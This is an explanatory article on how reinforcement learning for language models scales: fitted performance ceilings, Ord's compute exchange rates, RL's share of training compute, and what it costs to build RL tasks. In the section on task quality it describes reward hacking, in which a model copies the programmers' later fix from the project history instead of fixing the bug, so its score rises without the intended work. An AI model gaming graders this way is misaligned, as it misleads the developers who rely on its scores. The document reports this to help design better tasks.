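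These forecasts are narrower than a pretraining law because they do not carry over from small models to large ones. According to Interconnects' *How to scale RL*, the RL method begins with one or a handful of base models, and each fitted curve forecasts the rest of a run already under way. The forecast also assumes that training stays stable, since the formula does not account for breakdowns. When the team copied DeepSeek's GRPO recipe, training broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many rollouts hit the length limit before reaching an answer.

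### What raises the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of their recipe at a time and fitted a new curve for each version. Some changes moved the ceiling, and others mostly affected how fast the model approached it. The last column of the table below is calculated from the fitted values.

| Run | Ceiling A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) | GPU-hours for 90% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
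| 8-billion model, standard settings | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 | 8,000 |
| Same, with longer rollouts | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 | 36,000 |
| Same, with larger batches | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 | 40,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 | 16,000 |

Longer rollouts (up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000) and larger batches both raised the ceiling but slowed the early part of the run. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard run had made about 70 percent of its total gain, and the run with longer rollouts about 12 percent. A developer who compared the two at that point would have picked the standard run, which had the lower ceiling. The larger model clearly had both a higher ceiling and faster early progress. It passed the small model's best score with a sixth of the RL compute.

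The most surprising change was doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Separate chips generate the rollouts and update the model, and they run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update uses the ratio between these probabilities to correct for rollouts that came from a slightly older copy of the model, and small rounding errors can distort that correction.

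Changing the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into parameter updates, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. DAPO, a popular successor to GRPO, stops a token from influencing the update once its probability has moved too far. CISPO, which Khatri and colleagues chose, keeps such tokens in the update but caps their weight. DAPO's ceiling also changed with the choice of cut-off.

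Other choices mainly affected speed, such as how to scale the advantages and whether the chips generating rollouts should wait for a full batch or take up new parameters as soon as they were ready. Not waiting greatly reduced idle time. The two groups overlap, though. The paper's summary lists task selection among the choices that mostly affect speed, but in its experiment, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90 percent of the time also raised the ceiling.

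The sizes of these effects depend on the rest of the recipe. After combining the best choices, the team undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Every version reached nearly the same ceiling, within the 0.02 margin, and they differed mostly in how fast they got there. Even removing the 32-bit arithmetic made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still hurt Scout. So the rise from 0.52 to 0.61 measures the damage that rounding did in a weaker recipe, and a developer with a good recipe should not expect 32-bit arithmetic to add as much. The rise also shows that a plateau can come from a fault in the training method, so a team that saw its model level off at 0.52 might have wrongly concluded that RL could not improve it further.

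Even with a perfect recipe, performance would have a ceiling, because the formula holds only for a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, suggest one reason. They compared solutions to 240 questions from Alibaba's Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics, sampling 16 attempts per question each time. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, which suggests that RL had concentrated the model's answers on favoured strategies. In 12.7 percent of its answers, the trained model used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 attempts. The original model may still have been able to use it, since a strategy that appears once in a hundred attempts will usually be missing from 16. If most of the gain comes from choosing good strategies more often, improvement has to slow once the model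 nearly always chooses them.

New tasks can start a new curve with a higher ceiling, and developers do add them. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.2 in August 2026, it said it had greatly increased training compute on coding tasks and widened the range of environments (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2*). Gains between versions of a commercial model therefore don't follow a single curve like those Khatri and colleagues fitted.

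The ceiling is also specific to one kind of test. When Khatri and colleagues trained on mathematics and code together, the two pass rates followed separate curves, with B at 2.05 for mathematics and 1.09 for code. In runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate was still rising on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. A developer who wants a generally better model may therefore stop benefiting from such a run before the fitted curve levels off.

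### Dividing the compute among tasks, attempts and steps

A given amount of RL compute can go toward more tasks per step, more attempts at each task or more steps. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured the budget in rollouts:

rollouts = tasks per step × attempts per task × steps

With 1.6 million rollouts and 32 tasks per step, a developer could make 16 attempts at each task and train for 3,125 steps, or make 128 attempts at each task and train for only 390. Making more attempts at the same task allows a more reliable comparison between them, but leaves fewer parameter updates.

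The team used about 120,000 hours of Nvidia H200 chip time to find the best division for three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For the main experiments, they sorted mathematics problems by how often one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already solved them. It solved the easy ones in 30 to 60 percent of attempts and the hard ones in at most about 6 percent.

The best number of attempts per task rose with the budget up to a point. On the easy problems it levelled off at around 512, and going as high as 2,048 brought no further improvement. Runs with few attempts per task improved quickly at first but reached a plateau sooner. This gives developers another reason to be careful about how they interpret a plateau, since a run with 8 attempts per task may have levelled off when the same model could still improve with 64.

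The best number of attempts per problem was lower for hard problems than for easy ones. The table of probabilities above helps to explain why. If a model solves a task 1 percent of the time, going from 16 attempts to 128 makes a useful comparison about five times as likely but takes eight times as much compute. On tasks that the model never solves, the extra attempts are wasted. With a limited budget, it is better to make more updates on the hard problems where some progress is already possible.

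On easy problems, the extra attempts mostly help the model get the same problem right every time, while on hard ones they help it solve problems it had never solved before. The team measured this by taking groups of four attempts and counting the problems where all four were right and those where at least one was.

On easy problems, varying the number of tasks in each step changed the final score by about 2 percent, compared with 9 percent for the number of attempts. On hard problems, the two effects were similar, at 2 and 3 percent.

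Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts had almost no effect when they held the total batch size fixed. But they tried only 8 to 32 attempts, while the *Playbook* experiments used 8 to 2,048, so the results are compatible.

In a simple theoretical setting where each task is learned separately, taking more training steps would work better than making more attempts per task. This does not hold for language models because their tasks share parameters, so an update that helps with one problem can hurt another. The *Playbook* reports that some easy problems the model initially solved about half the time ended with pass rates near zero. Making more attempts per task spread the improvement more evenly across problems.

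### Larger models and repeated tasks

The study of Llama 4 Scout compared only two models, which also differ in design. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked at size more systematically. They used GRPO to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Their measure was the error rate L on 500 held-out problems, and they fitted this law:

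log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters, and k(N) is the rate at which it learns from compute. If k were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the error rate by about a fifth, from 60 percent to 48 and then to 38. Under the formula for k, larger models learn faster, but the rate approaches a limit, K_max, and reaches half that limit at N₀ parameters.

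Larger models learned more from each problem throughout the range of sizes. For a fixed amount of compute, larger models did better up to 32 billion parameters, but beyond that the advantage began to shrink. With small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because each of its training steps used less compute, so it could take more of them.

This law has no ceiling below a perfect score, which contradicts the findings of Khatri and colleagues. This is probably because the runs were short, using up to about 10²⁰ FLOPs, around a sixtieth of the estimate for Olmo 3's RL. Khatri and colleagues got the same kind of over-optimistic result when they fitted a power law to too early a part of their long run. The comparison between model sizes is more useful than the law's prediction for much larger budgets.

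Tan and colleagues also tested how many times a developer can reuse each problem. They kept the total number of training examples fixed and drew them from smaller and smaller sets of problems. A 7-billion-parameter model did about as well when it saw each problem 25 times as when every problem was new, but it clearly overfitted when it saw each one 100 times.

In pretraining, by comparison, repeated text loses much of its value well before 25 passes. RL probably tolerates repetition better because each time the model returns to a problem, it trains on new solutions it has written. But the number of different problems still matters in longer runs. The *Playbook* found that with 6,000 problems, up to 512 attempts at each was worthwhile. With only 500, the best number was 256, and 512 led to overfitting.

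Training on one kind of task does not easily make up for a lack of training on another. The Qwen2.5 models improved on several mathematics tests that they had not trained on, but they gained little in programming and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that transfer varied with the model. After Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B trained on the same mathematics problems, their scores moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

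### A straight line, or the middle of a curve

Some companies report RL gains that show no sign of flattening. Meta says that Muse Spark's pass@1 and pass@16 on its training tasks both grew linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps. Pass@1 is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16 is the share that it solves at least once in 16 attempts. Microsoft AI (2026) says it designed the RL method for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce this kind of log-linear growth over many thousands of steps, and tracks the model's progress on competition mathematics and difficult programming problems.

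A log-linear law has this form:

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C/C_ref)

C_ref is a reference amount of compute, R₀ is now the score at that amount, and b sets the slope. Every doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. A pass rate can't exceed 100 percent, so its growth must eventually slow. This slowdown is hard to predict in practice because a saturating curve looks almost straight around its midpoint.

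The invented model from earlier shows how easily a reader could be misled. Suppose that its developer publishes five results, from 1,000 to 16,000 GPU-hours, and draws the best straight line through them:

| GPU-hours | True pass rate | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.322 | 0.320 |
| 2,000 | 0.370 | 0.375 |
| 4,000 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| 8,000 | 0.490 | 0.485 |
| 16,000 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 32,000 | 0.570 | 0.596 |
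| 64,000 | 0.589 | 0.651 |
| 256,000 | 0.604 | 0.761 |

Over the first five rows, the line is off by at most about 0.005. Ceilings differed by 0.02 between identical runs in the study by Khatri and colleagues, so nobody could tell from these results that the gains were about to shrink. The line is too high by 0.026 after one more doubling and by 0.157 at 256,000 hours. It reaches a perfect score at about 5 million hours, though this model can never score above 0.61.

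Cheng, Huang and colleagues made this comparison by training Qwen3-14B twice, once on 48,000 mathematics problems and once on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of each run, then continued training to step 350, bringing the total compute to nearly twice that of the first 200 steps. Over those first 200 steps, the two laws were often nearly indistinguishable, and on average each explained over 99 percent of the variation in scores.

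The model trained only on mathematics then stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, so the line increasingly overestimated its later scores. In both runs, predictions for mathematics tests remained good up to twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were much less reliable. Individual tests were also noisier than their average.

The team has a theoretical explanation of why both laws fit so well. In a simplified model with one training task, RL gradually raises the probability that the model chooses a strategy that works. Either law can follow this process closely over a limited stretch, with an error that grows no faster than the square of the change in that probability. If the probability changes by 30 percentage points or less, the error stays below 1 percent. A good fit over such a stretch is therefore nearly guaranteed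 and can't show whether there is a ceiling.

For Muse Spark and MAI-Thinking-1, this means a straight line is decent evidence about the next doubling of RL compute but weak evidence about the next tenfold increase. Meta's line for the training tasks is even weaker evidence about new problems, because a model can keep improving at tasks it has practised after it stops improving at others. A developer could still get a long straight line by adding harder tasks, moving to a new curve each time the old one began to flatten.

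Forecasts also depend on how performance is measured. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play two video games, Starpilot and Craftax. The average game score did not rise smoothly with compute, so it was a poor basis for forecasts. They then compared the trained players on the same set of game levels, counted the higher score on each level as a win, and gave every player an Elo rating like those used in chess. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by 224 to 241 points for each tenfold increase. On the usual Elo scale, a player trained with ten times the compute of another would beat it nearly four times out of five. Unlike a pass rate, an Elo rating has no fixed maximum, so this trend could continue for longer.

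Even so, the best network size for a given budget in Craftax generally grew with compute, but not always. Zheng and colleagues conclude that RL does not follow a scaling law in every environment. Their networks were tiny and were not language models, so the slopes are not evidence about Muse Spark. But the same doubt arises if a developer measures a curve on mathematics problems and wants to use it for long software projects, where nobody has yet published a comparable test.

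## Comparing reinforcement learning with pretraining and longer reasoning

A flattening curve shows that additional RL compute is producing smaller gains, but a developer also needs to know what gains the same money would produce elsewhere. The developer could pretrain a larger model or let the existing one reason for longer before answering, which raises inference compute. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford compared all three options in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He concluded that RL is by far the least efficient, and that its cost had seemed low only because developers started with so little RL.

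### Ord's exchange rates

Ord began with two charts that OpenAI published in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. Both plot accuracy on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, against the logarithm of compute. In one, 100 times more RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent. In the other, 100 times more inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

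Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 16.5 points through RL and 30 through longer reasoning. Ord treats the ratio as one half, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 percent takes 100 times as much inference compute, but would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. By the same rule, a tenfold increase in RL compute gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by √10, or about three.

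A later OpenAI chart, which follows o1 and then o3 through training, has a similar slope. The score rose from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. Ord also notes that o3, with about ten times as much RL as o1, matched o1's scores using a third as many tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third of o3's tokens on tests of software repair and graduate-level science. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but this is weak evidence because OpenAI has not published GPT-5's training compute.

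To bring in pretraining, Ord used estimates by Jones (2021) and by Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Matching one of those jumps would take 1,000 times more inference or, with twice as many tenfold increases, a million times more RL. His rates imply these equivalents:

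| Gain | Pretraining | Inference | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenfold increase in RL | 2.2x | 3.2x | 10x |
| AIME score from 20 to 80 percent | 22x | 100x | 10,000x |
| One GPT generation | 100x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

### Why the early increases were cheap

Even at these rates, RL was a good buy at first. Suppose RL uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining. Ten times more RL brings it to 10 percent, and total training compute goes from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining figure, an increase of about 9 percent. Getting the same gain from pretraining would more than double the total. The comparison changes as RL grows:

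| RL relative to pretraining | Total training compute if RL grows tenfold | Total if pretraining provides the same gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09x | 2.1x |
| 10% | 1.8x | 2.0x |
| 100% | 5.5x | 1.6x |
| 1,000% | 9.2x | 1.1x |

Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, adding more RL is much more expensive than adding more pretraining, if the developer still has enough text for the larger pretraining run.

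In November 2025 Ord estimated that developers had already increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training compute. A second millionfold increase would multiply the total by close to a million. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, he calculates that this increase would mean replacing every chip with five data centres the size of the original and using five years of the world's electricity.

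### Paying for longer reasoning

RL is a one-off cost, while longer reasoning costs more every time someone uses the model. At Ord's rates, ten times more RL improves a model about as much as reasoning 3.2 times longer. The extra RL costs nine times what the developer has already spent on RL, and the longer reasoning adds 2.2 times the original inference bill. RL is cheaper if the model's original lifetime inference bill is more than about four times the RL spending so far.

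For example, a developer that has spent $100 million on RL and expects to spend $1 billion answering users could get the same improvement by spending $900 million on more RL or about $2.2 billion on longer reasoning. If it expected to spend only $200 million answering users, longer reasoning would cost about $430 million. Ord says that leading developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so RL could remain more cost-effective than longer reasoning for some time after it stops being more cost-effective than pretraining. But a developer can reserve longer reasoning for the questions that need it.

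The effects of RL and longer reasoning are also hard to separate, because RL teaches models to use longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model from which Anthropic probably made it. At the same answer length, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning for about 30 times as long.

A reader commenting on the forum version of Ord's essay, *How well does RL scale*, asked whether Grok 4 without its RL could match the finished model if it had 100 times more inference compute. The reader thought it could not, because RL raises the level at which extra reasoning stops helping. If that is right, the exchange rate holds only for tasks that the model could solve without RL by thinking longer. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that the developer then has to pay for both.

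Ord doubts that most customers would pay for a thousandfold increase in inference, which would raise a typical subscriber's spending from about $1 a day to $1,000. He thinks $10 a day is near the limit for most people, though businesses might pay far more for work such as coding. One reader expected people to pay more because models that can finish longer tasks do more valuable work.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score around 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold over the eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate. If costs fall by a factor of 5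 to 10 each year, a threefold increase in the cost of an answer would be reversed in six to nine months.

Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks may exaggerate this fall in costs, since small models distilled from larger ones tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use. Falling costs also help least with the newest capabilities, which frontier developers are trying to sell. Ord is right that someone has to pay the high initial price, but that price is temporary.

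### Information per FLOP

Ord also argues that we should expect RL to learn slowly. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares how much information pretraining and RL provide, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, identifying the next token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits of information. A model that already predicts text well learns less from each token, and Ord estimates that it gains about 3 bits. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model gains at most one bit per attempt. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For a million-token attempt, which a long software task may require, it is about 3 million times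 less.

RL usually provides even less than one bit, because a result that the model could have predicted carries little information. The essay *Bits per sample* gives the formulas for a one-token answer. If the model has probability p of getting it right:

information from seeing the right answer = −log₂ p

average information from a pass-or-fail grade = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Chance of a right answer | Seeing the right answer | Pass-or-fail grade |
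|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.97 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 1% | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A grade gives a model as much information as the right answer only once the model succeeds half the time. This helps explain why RL works best with a strong base model and tasks of suitable difficulty.

But these are limits on what a model could learn, and they count all information equally. The exact wording of a careless online comment contains many bits that are useless to almost everyone, while success or failure at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. Ord makes this point himself, and adds that graders can provide more information by giving partial credit. He guesses that RL still does well because it teaches a narrow range of skills in great depth, and that because it provides little information, it will produce weaker gains on tasks outside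 the training set. The poor transfer from mathematics to other subjects in several RL experiments fits that guess.

This argument has another problem as an explanation of the exchange rates. A forum commenter, whom Ord addresses as Jacob, pointed out that a constant disadvantage doesn't change the slope of a curve plotted against the logarithm of compute. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining, its curve would sit four tenfold steps to the right, but each further tenfold increase in compute would add as much as it does in pretraining. For RL to have a shallower slope, its disadvantage has to grow during training.

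Reinforcement learning could need more compute for the same gain if attempts get longer during training. While DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, its early experiment with reasoning, the average response lengthened from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over roughly 8,000 steps. If length grows in proportion to the number of steps, a run with ten times as many steps uses 100 times as much compute, because the average step also uses ten times as much. If the score also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, it rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute as it would if attempts stayed the same length.

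That would account for a good part of the effect Ord observed, though he accepted that it probably doesn't explain everything. Jacob also suspected overfitting, because developers had increased RL compute much faster than their supply of tasks. He expected the slope to improve as they bought more tasks. At Ord's rates, matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute takes a million-fold increase in RL compute, so the RL multiple is the cube of the pretraining multiple. Jacob guessed that the right power was between 1.5 and 2, which would reduce the RL increase needed for a GPT generation to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold.

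### How reliable the exchange rates are

The comparison between RL and inference is based mostly on one company's models and one kind of mathematics test. Epoch AI objects that Ord had to estimate slopes from a handful of points, on charts where OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes. Ord later found a labelled version that confirmed the hundredfold range. Percentage points are harder to gain near either end of the scale, but the RL gain on the o1 charts is still half the inference gain when measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). The factor of two therefore seems accurate for o1 and o3 on AIME.

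The figure of a million is much less certain because it depends on the product of two rough exponents. Under Ord's rates, it is 100^(1.5 × 2). If RL needed 1.5 times as many tenfold increases as inference, instead of twice as many, the figure would fall to about 32,000. If RL needed the same number as inference, it would fall to 1,000. The first exponent, 1.5, is the less reliable of the two because both estimates behind it predate o1, and Jones's experiments used board games.

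Better methods could also make the slope steeper. Epoch AI points out that, in the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as fast per tenfold increase in compute as GRPO on comparable benchmarks. Doubling RL's slope would be enough to match inference's. But those runs used much less compute than o1's, and GRPO was easy to beat because the team's implementation of it eventually broke down. Epoch AI argues more persuasively that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was a few percent of the total, so the o1 and o3 curves probably understate what a developer can achieve with more effort.

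On the other hand, Ord's straight lines may flatter RL, because pass rates eventually level off on a fixed set of tasks.

RL and pretraining compute probably don't trade off at a single rate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* measured the trade-off in small models and found that, at low budgets, extra RL was a poor substitute for a stronger starting model. RL became more valuable once the model was good enough, and its best share of compute rose from 5 to 32 percent for a 20-million-parameter model. In the simplified mathematical model of *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share rises and later falls. The rate also depends on how a developer combines the stages. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026), a method that combines midtraining with RL did better on new problems than separate stages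 at almost every budget.

### How much of training is now RL

Ord's forecast depends on how close RL compute already is to pretraining compute, and few developers publish enough to work this out. DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of RL for R1-Zero. Khatri and colleagues put that at 3.75 percent of pretraining, which implies about 2.7 million chip-hours for the base model. RL's share could be much lower when measured in FLOPs instead of chip-hours, as it was for Olmo 3.

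Khatri and colleagues also report that RL compute rose more than tenfold from o1 to o3, with a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. These increases alone don't show how much compute RL used relative to pretraining. Ord gives a hypothetical example in which o1's RL compute was 1 percent of pretraining compute, which would put o3's at around 10 percent. In a chart from xAI's launch video for Grok 4, RL appears to use about as much compute as pretraining.

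In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and AI industries, give estimates for two other companies. The estimates cover all post-training.

| Model | Share relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | About 0.6% | RL, in FLOPs |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% | RL, in chip-hours |
| Alibaba's Qwen, January 2026 | About 5% | Post-training, analysts' estimate |
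| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at launch | Under 5% | Post-training, analysts' estimate |
| Grok 4 | About 100% | RL, company's launch chart |

Kourabi and Patel think Google increased post-training's share of compute for Gemini 3 but still used relatively little. In November 2025, Ord believed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all still used less compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though probably not much less.

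With shares this different, developers will reach the point where scaling up RL requires a large increase in total training compute at different times. A developer that uses 5 percent as much compute for RL as for pretraining can increase RL compute tenfold by using 43 percent more training compute in total. Another tenfold increase would quadruple the total. A developer in xAI's apparent position would already need much more total training compute to scale RL up substantially.

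### Ord's forecast and the releases since

In October 2025, Ord expected that scaling RL by a further 10x would provide perhaps "another jump" in reasoning beyond GPT-5. By November, he expected "another jump or two" from a further 10x or 100x, and thought that cheap RL scaling would end there.

Companies have released much better models since then, but the forecast is hard to judge because it was about what RL compute could do cheaply, and the companies have not disclosed how much RL went into those models. They may have used up the one or two jumps that Ord allowed for, found more efficient methods, or gained more from pretraining. Ord's pessimism about overall progress depended on pretraining having stalled, but Kourabi and Patel wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had made significant gains by scaling it up, and that OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems.

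Falling running costs are the clearest challenge to Ord, who expected most further progress to require longer reasoning and higher bills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls the new model a major step up from Opus 5, released two months earlier, and says it costs 40 percent less to run. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports an early test in which both models had to audit and repair a 200,000-line codebase. Opus 5.5 took under three hours, while Opus 5 took over 20 and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

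Models can evidently improve without reasoning for longer, which is consistent with Ord's own rates. He found that ten times more RL let a model reach the same score with a third of the tokens, so a 2.5-fold saving is about what one tenfold increase in RL would produce. That saving also comes from a single early test, and users may use the saved tokens on harder tasks.

### Gains on the same base model

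Comparing two releases with the same base model would be a better test, because any gain between them must come from post-training. Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI used GPT-4o as the base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of improvement came only from post-training and more RL compute. If so, RL and other post-training methods improved the models a great deal without a larger base model. The comparison doesn't show how much improvement a given amount of RL produces, because the tasks and methods also changed.

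ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, claims more broadly that improvements within a model generation are "entirely due to post-training", and gives Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 as examples. It cites no source for the claim that each pair shares a base model.

Anthropic's documents neither confirm nor rule this out for Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model as "an upgrade to Claude Opus 5", which could mean new post-training, further pretraining or both. For Sonnet 5.5, a sister model, Anthropic says only that "substantial post-training" followed pretraining. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the European market lists no other model on which Opus 5 depends, but it covers only Opus 5.

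An earlier Claude generation casts doubt on the general rule. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, the training data for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ran to August 2025, which fits a shared base model, while the data for Opus 4.7 ran to January 2026. Anthropic may have trained a new base model or continued training the old one on newer text. Post-training data could also explain the later date, but five months of new knowledge more likely came from further training on ordinary text.

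Even if Opus 5 and 5.5 share a base model, some of the gain between them could come from distillation during supervised fine-tuning rather than from RL, since Anthropic already had a model of similar strength, Claude Fable 5.1. Among other developers' models, ChinaTalk reports that RL brought most of the gains for Mistral Large 4, while supervised fine-tuning seems to have contributed more than RL for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6.

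## Supplying reinforcement learning with tasks

The gains from RL level off on a fixed set of tasks, so a developer that keeps adding RL compute has to keep finding new tasks. Pretraining could draw on the whole web, but Kourabi and Patel point out that people have to build most RL tasks from scratch.

### An environment, a task and a grader

Early in 2026, Barber and Denain reported in Epoch AI's newsletter what they had learned from 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. They use "environment" to mean the software the model works in and the actions it can take there. Each task has a prompt that sets a goal and a grader that scores the attempt.

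In a typical coding task, the environment is a copy of a software project from just before its programmers fixed a bug. The model can edit and run the code. The prompt is a request to fix the bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. Tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and tests that already passed must still pass.

For an office task, the environment might be an imitation of Excel containing a table of sales. The prompt is a request for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's spreadsheet with a correct one. One imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one.

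A lot of office work, such as making slide decks, has no single correct result. ChinaTalk reports that data companies hire experts such as consultants and designers to write a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring each deck. A language model can then do the scoring.

### What makes a task worth using

The people Barber and Denain spoke to worried most about cheating. RL strengthens whatever earns a high score, so if a model can score well without doing the intended work, it will learn to do so. This is called reward hacking. In the coding example, the copy of the project may still include later history that contains the programmers' own fix, which the model can look up.

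Suppose a model makes 64 attempts, fixing the bug without copying in two and copying the later fix in six. All eight attempts get full marks, so three quarters of the reinforcement goes to copying. The pass rate rises as the model copies more often, and the developer's training curve appears to show normal improvement. One founder said that making a task robust takes many rounds of checking. Models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, but it was still the main concern.

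A task's pass rate also matters, because in RL the model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts at the same task. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2 percent pass rate, 64 attempts have a 73 percent chance of including a success. If no attempt succeeds, the task may be very hard or impossible. A developer can find out which by having another person try to solve it without seeing the answer.

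One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time, probably because the model then has only 30 points left to gain and the same compute could go to a task with more room for improvement. The task still provides a learning signal at that point. Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, measures the signal from a pass-or-fail task by the variance of its score, p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. The variance is 0.25 at 50 percent, 0.21 at both 30 and 70 percent, and 0.02 at 2 percent. Khatri and colleagues used a cut-off of 90 percent, so 70 is a rule of thumb. Developers also want a range of difficulties, so that the model can start learning from harder tasks as it outgrows the easier ones.

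Tasks are more useful for training when they share skills with other tasks. Learning to trace an error message through one project should help with others, unlike learning a trick that works only in that project. A task's difficulty doesn't show how much a model will learn from it. According to Zhang, the paper on SWE-smith, a system that generates coding tasks, found that difficulty ratings predicted whether a model could solve a task but not how much training on it helped.

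### Why a cheap task can waste money

*Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) begins its argument for expensive tasks with the cost of training on them. The three work at Mechanize, which sells RL tasks for software engineering. They priced tokens at $15 per million, the rate xAI charged for Grok 4 output, because a developer that uses its chips for RL can't also use them to generate tokens for sale.

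| Step | August 2025 | Forecast for a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per attempt | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Cost per attempt | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Cost of 64 attempts, one training run | $96 | $480 |
| Cost over five runs | $480 | $2,400 |

The figure of 100,000 tokens comes from Mechanize's own experience with difficult tasks. The figure of 500,000 is an extrapolation based on Epoch AI's observation that attempts were getting about five times longer each year.

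Paying for better tasks makes more sense when the compute for each task is expensive. If the compute costs $2,400 per task, a $100 task costs $2,500 in all and a $1,000 task costs $3,400, so the $1,000 task is worth buying if the model learns at least 36 percent more from it. If the compute cost only $100, the totals would be $200 and $1,100, and the model would have to learn at least five and a half times as much from the $1,000 task.

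Mechanize stands to gain from this conclusion, and the $2,400 is a rough figure. The selling price is the right measure only if the developer could have sold the tokens. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic has more demand than it can serve, which supports using the selling price. A developer with idle chips should count only what it costs to run them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's cost of serving customers was about 15 percent of its revenue. At that ratio, the $2,400 would be about $360.

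Other simplifications make the figure too low. It leaves out the training updates that follow the attempts and is based on only one group of 64 attempts per task in each run. In the longer runs by Khatri and colleagues, each problem got about 160 attempts, which would cost $1,200 at $7.50 each.

An essay on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives a much wider range of $10 to $1,000 for training on one hard software task, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader replied that this was 10 or 100 times too low. The argument against using very cheap tasks is convincing wherever compute costs hundreds of dollars per task, but nobody outside the leading companies can say what the right price for a task is.

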